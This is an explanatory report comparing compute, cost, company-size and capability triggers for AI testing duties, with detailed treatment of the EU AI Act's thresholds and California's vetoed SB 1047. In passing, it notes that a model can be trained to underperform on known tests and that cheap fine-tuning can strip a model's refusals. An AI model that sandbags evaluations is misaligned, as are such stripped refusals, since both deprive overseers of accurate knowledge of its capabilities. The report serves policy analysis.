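# Should AI testing duties follow model capability or developer size?

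## What decides whether an AI developer must test its model

Several governments now require developers of the most advanced AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, or to publish what testing they did. These abilities include helping a novice make a biological weapon and breaking into computer networks. Most AI models have no such abilities. Universities, start-ups and hobbyists train many of these models, and requiring them all to run the same tests would waste most of the effort. Lawmakers therefore have to choose a trigger, which is a fact about a model or the company behind it that brings the legal duty into force.

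Computing power was the first trigger. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first measure in force to use it, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. According to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, three US states had enacted statutes by August 2026 and Congress was weighing several bills. ARI also alleges that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of advanced models on criteria it has not specified. If that is right, it shows why a stated trigger is useful, because without one developers cannot tell, while planning a model, what the government will ask of it.

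### Four kinds of trigger

Lawmakers have used or proposed four kinds of trigger, and they differ a good deal in who can check them and how early.

| Trigger | What it measures | Who can measure it | When the figure exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train the model | The developer; cloud companies can help check | As an estimate before training, as a final total when training ends |
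| Training cost | The price of that computation | The developer, using market prices | As an estimate before training |
| Company size | Revenue or research spending | The company and its auditors | Before training, whatever the model turns out to be |
| Measured capability | What the model can do in tests | The developer, or outsiders with access to the model | After training; before release only if somebody tests in time |

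The timing in the last column limits what a law can require with each trigger. If nobody has the figure until training ends, a law cannot use it to require precautions during training, such as protecting a half-finished model from theft.

### Counting training compute

Training a model means feeding it a huge amount of text, images or other data and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model, until its predictions improve. Each addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

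FLOP is a count of operations, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI training, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that threshold in a week would take about 53,000 such chips running at full speed, and the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws would take ten times as many.

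Nobody has to tally the operations one at a time. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explain the usual shortcut. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter. The backward pass, in which the computer works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many again, so four. Two and four make six:

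training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The word "active" is there because some models, known as mixtures of experts, switch on only part of their parameters for any given token.

A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, and 20 trillion training tokens would take an estimated 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. That is above the EU threshold and about an eighth of the US one. If the model used only 20 billion of its parameters at a time, the total would drop to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, below both thresholds.

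For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the shortcut formula, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 they got from a detailed calculation. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, a developer may use any method it believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. That margin doesn't matter for most models, but it does for the hypothetical one. Its reported 1.2 × 10^25 is compatible with a true figure anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU threshold.

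A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues put the achieved share at 20% to 60% for language models. At 40%, a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, each with a peak near 10^15 FLOP per second, would finish training the hypothetical model in about 35 days. Outsiders can check this estimate more easily, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model's design or data. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates so that a regulator can look for a mismatch.

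They also set out how early a developer knows how much compute a training run will use. The estimate is very uncertain three to twelve months before training, when the company is planning its data centres. It is reliable in the last two weeks before training, because the company has by then committed the chips and fixed the design. The developer knows the exact figure only when the run ends, typically two to six months later. A compute trigger can therefore warn a regulator about a model before it exists, which the model's test results cannot do.

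Deciding which computation to include in the total is harder than it looks from the formula. The European Commission's general rule is to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with another model and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety evaluations and failed experiments. In distillation, where a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, the developer may also leave out the computation used to train the stronger model, so a capable model can have a modest total.

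Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the compute used in the main training run, called pre-training, because, they say, later refinement usually adds only about 1% to the total. Their argument is now out of date. A year later, Erben and colleagues reported that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later stages, to improve the model's reasoning.

### Cost, company size and capability

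Training cost is compute multiplied by a price, and people can disagree about the price. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million. They assume an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and they exclude staff and all experiments before the final run. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how to draft such laws, puts the cost of a run that size at more than $100 million. The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the $100 million threshold in a bill that California's legislature passed and the governor vetoed. Heim and Koessler also cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, so a fixed cost threshold corresponds to a larger model each year. The advantage of using cost is that it gives some indication of who can afford to comply.

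Company size decides more directly whether a developer must test its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. A company can find its revenue or research budget in its accounts before it trains anything, and auditors can confirm the figure. There is no dispute about which computing operations to count. However, the accounts don't show what any given model can do, and a start-up with rich investors and no sales can still train a powerful one.

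Lawmakers' underlying concern is capability. Evaluators measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks, and with red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. Both need a trained model, so the developer learns whether the law applies only after paying for training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists three further problems: two evaluators may choose different tests for the same ability and reach different answers, a developer may train its model to do badly on a known test, and a failure to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

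Basing a duty to test on capability is also circular. If a law requires thorough testing only of models with dangerous capabilities, a developer has to test its model to find out whether the requirement applies. One way out is to start with a simple screen. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as an initial filter to decide which models get a proper evaluation, then using the results of that evaluation to decide what safeguards the developer must add.

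### Two ways to be wrong

Compute, cost and company size are easily measured proxies for risk. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute lowers a model's error rate in training, a lower error rate tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk, though each of these relationships is imprecise.

Any trigger for testing duties will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Lawyers call a rule overinclusive if it covers too much and underinclusive if it covers too little. Lowering a compute threshold catches more dangerous models but also covers more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. A trigger based on capability tests has both problems too, since tests can overstate or understate a model's capabilities.

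Needless coverage is the easier error to count. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of about 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Each one creates work for its developer and for a regulator with limited staff. For this reason, Erben and colleagues recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26, arguing that the existing one would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The higher threshold would also exclude the hypothetical model above, whether or not it was dangerous.

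Dangerous models that the law leaves out are harder to identify, because nobody is obliged to examine them. One known case is MegaSyn, a specialised tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to find the most toxic compounds instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* uses this case to argue that some dangerous models need so little computation that no practical compute threshold would catch them.

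Lawmakers can also combine triggers. The EU covers models that pass a compute line *or* show high capability, so each test catches some of the models the other misses, but the law also covers more harmless models. The US states cover only models that pass a compute line *and* come from a company with high revenue, which spares more small firms but misses more of whatever dangerous models they build.

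### Testing duties and disclosure duties

A developer that passes a trigger may face a testing duty or only a disclosure duty. A testing duty legally requires it to evaluate its model for dangerous capabilities or failures, while a disclosure duty requires it to publish or report what testing was done. A developer that has never checked whether its model can help with biological weapons would breach a testing duty that includes biological risk, but it could comply with a pure disclosure duty by truthfully stating that it ran no such check.

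A duty to test is easily confused with a duty to disclose test results. Heim and Koessler write in one place that Executive Order 14110 required companies to conduct red-teaming, and in another that it required them to share the results of red-teaming. The EU AI Act does impose a testing duty, since developers of models above its threshold must evaluate them, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. The US state statutes lean towards disclosure. ARI calls them "frontier safety framework statutes", after the document in which a developer describes its own tests and safeguards, and whose contents the developer largely decides. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI complains that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past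 two years. ARI is an advocate for a stricter federal law, but a duty to disclose safety practices does not by itself require them to be adequate.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the main argument for disclosure, which is that sharing information adds little burden because companies already produce much of it for their own use. The report concedes that transparency alone neither repairs a harm nor prevents the next one, but it expects journalists, researchers and officials to use what companies publish. The trigger for a duty can also be less accurate when the duty is light. Heim and Koessler recommend pairing crude proxies with cheap obligations and keeping costly ones for triggers that track risk more closely. Making the developer of a harmless model publish a document is a smaller mistake than making it pay for months of expert red-teaming.

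The order of testing and release matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add a filter, retrain the model or switch it off on the day somebody finds a dangerous use, and the change reaches every user. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and a person who wants the dangerous ability has every reason to keep the old one and perhaps train it further. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that open models, once released, "cannot be moderated or rescinded", and suggests a lower compute threshold for them in at least some rules. The European Commission can order a developer to recall a model from the market, but that order would not reach copies already downloaded. A test a month after an open release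 comes too late to withdraw the model, though it can still warn people and give them time to prepare.

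## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption backed by designation

The EU's AI Act requires developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" to test them. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can do many different kinds of task. *Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of part of the law, defines systemic risk as serious effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society that stem from a model's "high-impact capabilities" and can spread at scale.

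The EU AI Act's underlying test is based on capability. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute is presumed to meet it, and the European Commission can also bring in a model that used less. The compute threshold matters a great deal in practice, and summaries of the law often mention only that part.

### How a model enters the category

The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the category if it has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators should establish with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, a law firm's copy of the lawmakers' explanatory notes, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the best models improve, so a model that equalled the best of 2023 probably wouldn't meet it now.

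A regulator would struggle to rely on this test alone, because it needs a finished model and evaluators can disagree about the result. According to Recital 111, people may also understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market, which is late for a testing duty. So Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.

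The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it. Recital 112, which *Chapter V* by the law firm Hannes Snellman links to Article 52, gives the reason for the early deadline. Developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold.

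The hypothetical model from the previous section uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and trains for 35 days. If the developer commits the chips on the day training starts, the developer has to notify the Commission by day 14, with three weeks of training left.

Developers must notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The duty therefore covers a developer that matches the best models with a fifth of the compute. However, no numerical threshold applies to such a developer, and at first only the developer may know how good its model is. If the Commission discovers a model that it should have been notified about, it can designate the model without a notification.

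A developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but it must show that its model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The Commission must reject arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated. The developer must base its case on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. A video generator might be a plausible candidate, since it can take an enormous amount of compute to train but be no help in writing malicious code.

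The Commission can also designate a model that has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act sets out what it must take into account. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* gives the opening criteria, which concern the size of the model and its training, and the full list runs as follows:

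- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
- training compute, or indicators of it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
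- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end-users.

The annex doesn't say how many criteria a model must meet or how much each one counts, so a developer whose model is well below 10^25 FLOP can't tell in advance whether the Commission will designate it. The user counts would also understate the reach of an open-weight model, because people can download it without registering, whereas a company that sells access through its own website knows how many customers have registered.

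The developer can ask the Commission to reassess a designated model, but only with new reasons and at least six months after the designation. The Commission must publish and update a list of the models in the category, while protecting trade secrets.

In practice, the compute figure determines whether the developer or the Commission has to do the work. Above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission and, if it objects to being covered, prove that its model is an exception. Below that threshold, unless the developer volunteers, the Commission has to notice the model, collect evidence and make a decision it can defend. It will often do this after release, when benchmark results and user numbers exist. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), a legal news summary, described the Commission as under-resourced for the job. The Scientific Panel is also new. The European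 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a press release for the start of enforcement that August, said that the panel had recently held its first meeting.

### What the developer then has to do

Under the testing duty in Article 55, a developer must evaluate its model using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. It must also conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming) as part of that evaluation. *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, also includes a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing, releasing or using the model. The developer must report serious incidents and, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), protect the model against theft and misuse.

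The Commission's press release lists the main dangers as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over the AI, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

Article 55 does not set a date for the tests. Lawmakers wrote in recital 114 that developers should evaluate a model, particularly before first placing it on the market. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but do not create duties of their own, so the requirement to test before release is a little weaker than it first appears.

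The "standardised protocols" also have no official version. EU law normally relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission has not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

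Developers use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice instead, but signing it does not bring the same presumption. A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a copy of the consolidated text. The testing duty is therefore binding, but what counts as a good enough test comes largely from the code and from conversations with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

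Those conversations have been going on since August 2025, when the duties began to apply. The European Commission calls them its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to request information, require a developer to reduce a risk, and issue fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also request access to a model to evaluate it, so it need not rely solely on the developer's own results.

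### Small companies get no exemption

Articles 51, 52 and 55 contain no threshold for revenue, staff or research spending. A start-up that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the same presumption as Google and must carry out the same evaluation. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, which is less than many start-ups have raised.

The Act makes some allowance for size, mostly in paperwork. Under Article 56, the reporting commitments in a code of practice must reflect differences in the size and capacity of the companies that sign it. The Code's safety chapter allows simplified compliance, which may include less reporting, for small and medium-sized companies and for "small mid-caps", which have just outgrown that category. These companies can also ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations. These allowances do not remove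 the duty in Article 55 to evaluate the model.

Lawmakers had a chance to change this in 2026, when they passed the first substantial amendment to the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that small mid-caps face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller companies, and it extends several existing concessions to small mid-caps. These include simpler technical documentation for high-risk systems, which are a separate category covering uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

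The Digital Omnibus amendment did not change Article 51. The Commission's online text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, marks every passage the amendment changed, and Articles 51 and 52 have no marks. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of them to Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the systemic-risk duties continue as planned. The amendment postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, which may be why people sometimes assume it delayed the whole Act.

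Releasing a model openly doesn't exempt its developer from the testing duty either. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a table of the duties, lists the exception for free open-source models beside only two documentation requirements.

### The lower line and the one-third rule

The Act has lighter duties for general-purpose models that carry no systemic risk, and here too the Commission uses compute to decide what is covered. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no numerical threshold, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines give an indicative one of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

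"Indicative" means that the number is a starting point. The German trade publication Digital Magazin explains in *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* that a specialised system for weather forecasting or transcription does not qualify even if it passes the threshold, because it isn't general. The law has two compute thresholds, a factor of 100 apart, with different duties above each.

| Training compute | Usual classification | Main duties |
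|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^23 FLOP | Not a general-purpose model | None under these rules |
| More than 10^23, up to 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model, if it can do a wide range of tasks | Keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose model with systemic risk, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | All of the above, plus evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

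The middle row contains disclosure and record-keeping duties but no testing duty. If the hypothetical model activates only a fifth of its parameters at a time, and so takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, it falls in this row. Its developer does not have to test it unless the model has high-impact capabilities anyway or the Commission designates it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model becomes the developer of a new model, with a developer's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was a model with systemic risk, those duties include testing. If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

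For the hypothetical model, a third is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly $2.8 million at Heim and Koessler's price. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has a total of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is nearly 1.3 × 10^25. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama without reaching the one-third threshold, but using the same amount to train a new model would trigger the presumption.

The rule protects the many firms that adapt a large model for their own customers from having to run a full evaluation, which would be disproportionate. Its weakness is that a small modification can matter a lot. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of the original compute, so the one-third rule does not cover whoever does it.

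### How many models are above 10^25 FLOP

Many developers don't publish their training compute, so there is no exact public count of models trained with 10^25 FLOP or more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, has identified 33 models that it estimates reach that threshold. It lists another 22 that it believes fall below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the count understates today's total. The list also covers models from around the world, whether or not the developer offers them in the EU, and doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately.

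The estimates vary considerably in quality. Epoch rates nine of the 33 as high-precision, typically because the developer disclosed the number of parameters and the amount of data, or the hardware and training time. It rates 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Eight of the speculative entries, among them OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. Epoch includes these eight because of how well they perform and how much hardware their developers have.

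When a developer doesn't disclose a language model's training compute, Epoch sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores. Using models whose compute is known, it fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese open-weight model, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

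Several models are so close to the threshold that even a good estimate would not show whether they exceed it. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, within the 30% margin that the Commission allows developers in their own reports. One of them, Inflection-2.5, is on the list even though its developer said it used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be about 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch assumed a higher total because the model outperformed its predecessor, which had used 10^25.

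Regulators have better information than Epoch because developers must send them the evidence with each notification. Outsiders don't have that evidence, so they will often be guessing whether a company should have notified the Commission.

The 33 models come from a dozen developers. Most are very large companies, but Mistral, a French company, and Inflection, a US start-up, have two models each. The EU presumption covers developers like these two regardless of their revenue, while a law with a high revenue threshold could exempt them even if they trained a model above the compute line.

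### Whether to raise the line

The threshold has not changed since lawmakers chose it in 2023, although the best models have improved. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list that have a numerical estimate, only two are above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose figure is speculative. The other 23 include GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. These were among the strongest models of their day, but it would be hard to argue that they match the most advanced models of late 2026. The presumption still covers them, even though they would probably not meet the capability test it stands in for.

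That mismatch is the best argument for a higher threshold, and Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 partly for this reason. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, a July article for the regulatory news service MLex, that France and Germany were also pushing for a higher threshold, but to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism.

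Raising the compute threshold is an imprecise way to help European firms. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exempt both Mistral models on Epoch's list from the presumption, but it would also exempt GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose developers can easily afford the tests. If the aim is to spare companies with little money, a revenue threshold would do so more directly.

The main argument against raising the threshold is that developers keep getting more capability from less computation. The 2025 LexisNexis summary lists efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as developments that undermine compute thresholds. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP using next year's methods could match today's best models in capability. If the threshold were raised to 10^26 FLOP, the law would no longer presume that the model's developer has to test it.

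Both arguments fit the wording of Article 51, which requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant changes. Better algorithms favour a lower threshold because developers can reach a given capability with fewer operations. More efficient hardware makes the same number of operations cheaper, which favours a higher threshold because more developers will cross the current one with models that are far from the best.

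CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, objects to compute thresholds as a significant departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should apply in the same way whatever technique a company uses. The objection has some force, since two equally capable models can fall on different sides of a threshold because one team trained more efficiently. It would have more force if the threshold were the only test, but a developer above it can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below it.

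The Commission can change the compute threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which amends limited parts of an existing law. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also use a delegated act to add benchmarks and indicators to the test. This power does not clearly allow an exemption for small companies, because it covers thresholds, benchmarks and indicators and does not mention developer size.

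The Commission has so far kept the 10^25 threshold, which still appears in the consolidated text of July 2026. An internal note from early 2026, described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to a change.

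According to the same internal note, the Commission had "de-prioritised" work on the systemic-risk criteria, though it was unclear whether that meant no action in 2026. Each increase in the compute threshold leaves more models to the Commission's judgement under Annex XIII, where it has no fixed cutoff to apply. If the Commission raises the threshold before deciding how to use those criteria, an efficient and dangerous model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would lose its current presumption. Its developer would then have to test it only if the developer admitted that it matched the most capable models, or the Commission found out that it did.

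## California's vetoed SB 1047: compute and training cost

At the end of August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, which would have created a testing duty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill combined thresholds for training compute and training cost, and Newsom's main objection was that smaller models could be just as dangerous.

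### What the final text required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if training it used more than 10^26 operations *and* that computation cost more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, created another covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning then had a developer's duties.

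The bill would have required developers to calculate the training cost themselves, using the average market price of cloud computing when training started, regardless of what they actually paid. A company that owned its chips would have had to use that price, and so would a start-up that got free computing from an investor.

The duties came in two stages. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included a testing procedure. The second stage came before the developer released the model or used it for anything except training and evaluation. At that point it had to:

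- assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm";
- record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.

Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm. From 2026, it would also have required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

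SB 1047 would have required developers to test covered models before release or internal use, whereas the EU AI Act mentions testing before release only in a recital, which is not binding. Under SB 1047, a company would have had to assess a new covered model before its own engineers could use it to write software.

The penalties were less strict. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order compliance after any violation. But the bill's main fine, up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation, would have applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped the tests for a model that turned out to be harmless would probably not have faced that fine.

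The bill was weakest on fine-tuning. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) pointed out in June that a small amount of further training can change how a model behaves. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI guidance that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, are enough to start changing a model's behaviour. The reported training data for GPT-4 was about 65 million times larger. The original developer would have had to anticipate what other people might do to its model with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, which the committee doubted was possible.

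### How falling prices would have narrowed the bill

The bill did not specify a chip or how efficiently to assume it runs, so the cost of 10^26 operations depends on the assumptions. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, and rents for $2 an hour. Then:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

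69.4 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

The bill would have covered this model. If chips rented for $1.44 an hour, the same training run would cost $100 million. At any lower price, the bill would not have applied to that run, and the cost threshold would determine how large a run had to be for the bill to cover it.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Approximate size a run must exceed to be covered |
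|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | 10^26 operations |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 10^26 operations |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 operations |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 operations |

Faster chips and better software reduce the number of chip-hours a run needs, which lowers its cost just as lower rents do. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, assuming a rent of $1.80 per chip-hour, which implies about 7 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip. On their assumptions, such a run would have been exempt from the start.

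If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years, the rate Heim and Koessler cite, the cost of the $139 million run would fall to the bill's $100 million threshold after about a year. The bill would also have raised its dollar thresholds with inflation from 2026, exempting slightly larger runs each year.

Because the bill fixed the price of computing at the start of a training run, a model would have stayed covered even if prices then fell. If one company started a run at $2 an hour and a rival later started an identical run at $1.40, only the first would have had to test its model. Opponents made this complaint in general terms in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, arguing that a company could face regulation "in perpetuity" while a competitor that trained its model six months later faced none.

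They were right about the inconsistency, which matters for safety as well as fairness. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it costs less to train, and the lower cost lets more developers build one.

State officials could have only partly corrected this, because the bill let them change its compute thresholds but not its dollar thresholds. It required California's Government Operations Agency to update the compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year thereafter, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as likely to cause critical harm. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the legislature might have to pass another law if the cost of a 10^26-operation training run fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous.

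The agency could therefore have narrowed the law freely but widened it only a little. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25, a run of that size would still have been exempt because it would have cost about $69 million.

### Why the bill had a cost threshold

Wiener added the cost threshold to reassure smaller companies. He announced the change at a town hall about the bill, where he said, "We're not looking to cover startups", according to Transformer's news report *Wiener*. Wiener (2024) made the same point in a July letter, describing models above the $100 million threshold as the work of large labs.

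The threshold applied to the model, not the company. Google could have trained a $20 million model without any duties under the bill, while a start-up that used $150 million worth of computing on one run would have had all of them. In practice, though, the threshold exempted any developer that could not obtain that much computing, including nearly all academics. The bill also aimed to improve academics' access to computing by planning a public cluster called CalCompute.

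Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, replied that even early-stage companies routinely had training costs above $100 million, citing several that had raised more than that from investors. But a company that raises $100 million need not spend it all on computing for a single model, and the Assembly committee put the most advanced models of the time at about a tenth of the bill's compute threshold. The firm also warned that three existing models already exceeded the 3 × 10^25 threshold for fine-tuning, but it misread that threshold, which counted only operations used to fine-tune a model that the bill already covered. The firm's point about the future was stronger, because training compute was growing about fourfold a year and well-funded start-ups might reach 10^26 operations before long.

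The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the second test was meant to keep the law useful as developers learned to get more from less compute. This version resembled the EU's law, with a compute threshold and a capability test as alternatives. A cost threshold later replaced the capability test, which had guarded against missing dangerous models. Because a model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, the narrower bill excluded models that were cheap to train.

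The committee's amendments removed a second provision based on capability. Under the earlier text, a developer could avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee agreed that the timing was confusing and saw little sense in exempting some of the largest models. After these changes, a model's capabilities no longer affected whether the bill applied to it, though they still determined what safeguards the developer needed.

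### Newsom's case for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He wrote that "smaller, specialized models" might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He gave no example, but MegaSyn, the drug-design tool that proposed thousands of toxic compounds, shows the worry is reasonable.

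In his veto message, Newsom hinted at two alternatives, one of which is a capability trigger. He asked whether the law should rely on cost and computation or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Only a law based on actual risks would cover a dangerous model from a small developer. But he did not say who would test the thousands of small models to find the dangerous ones, or who would pay for the testing.

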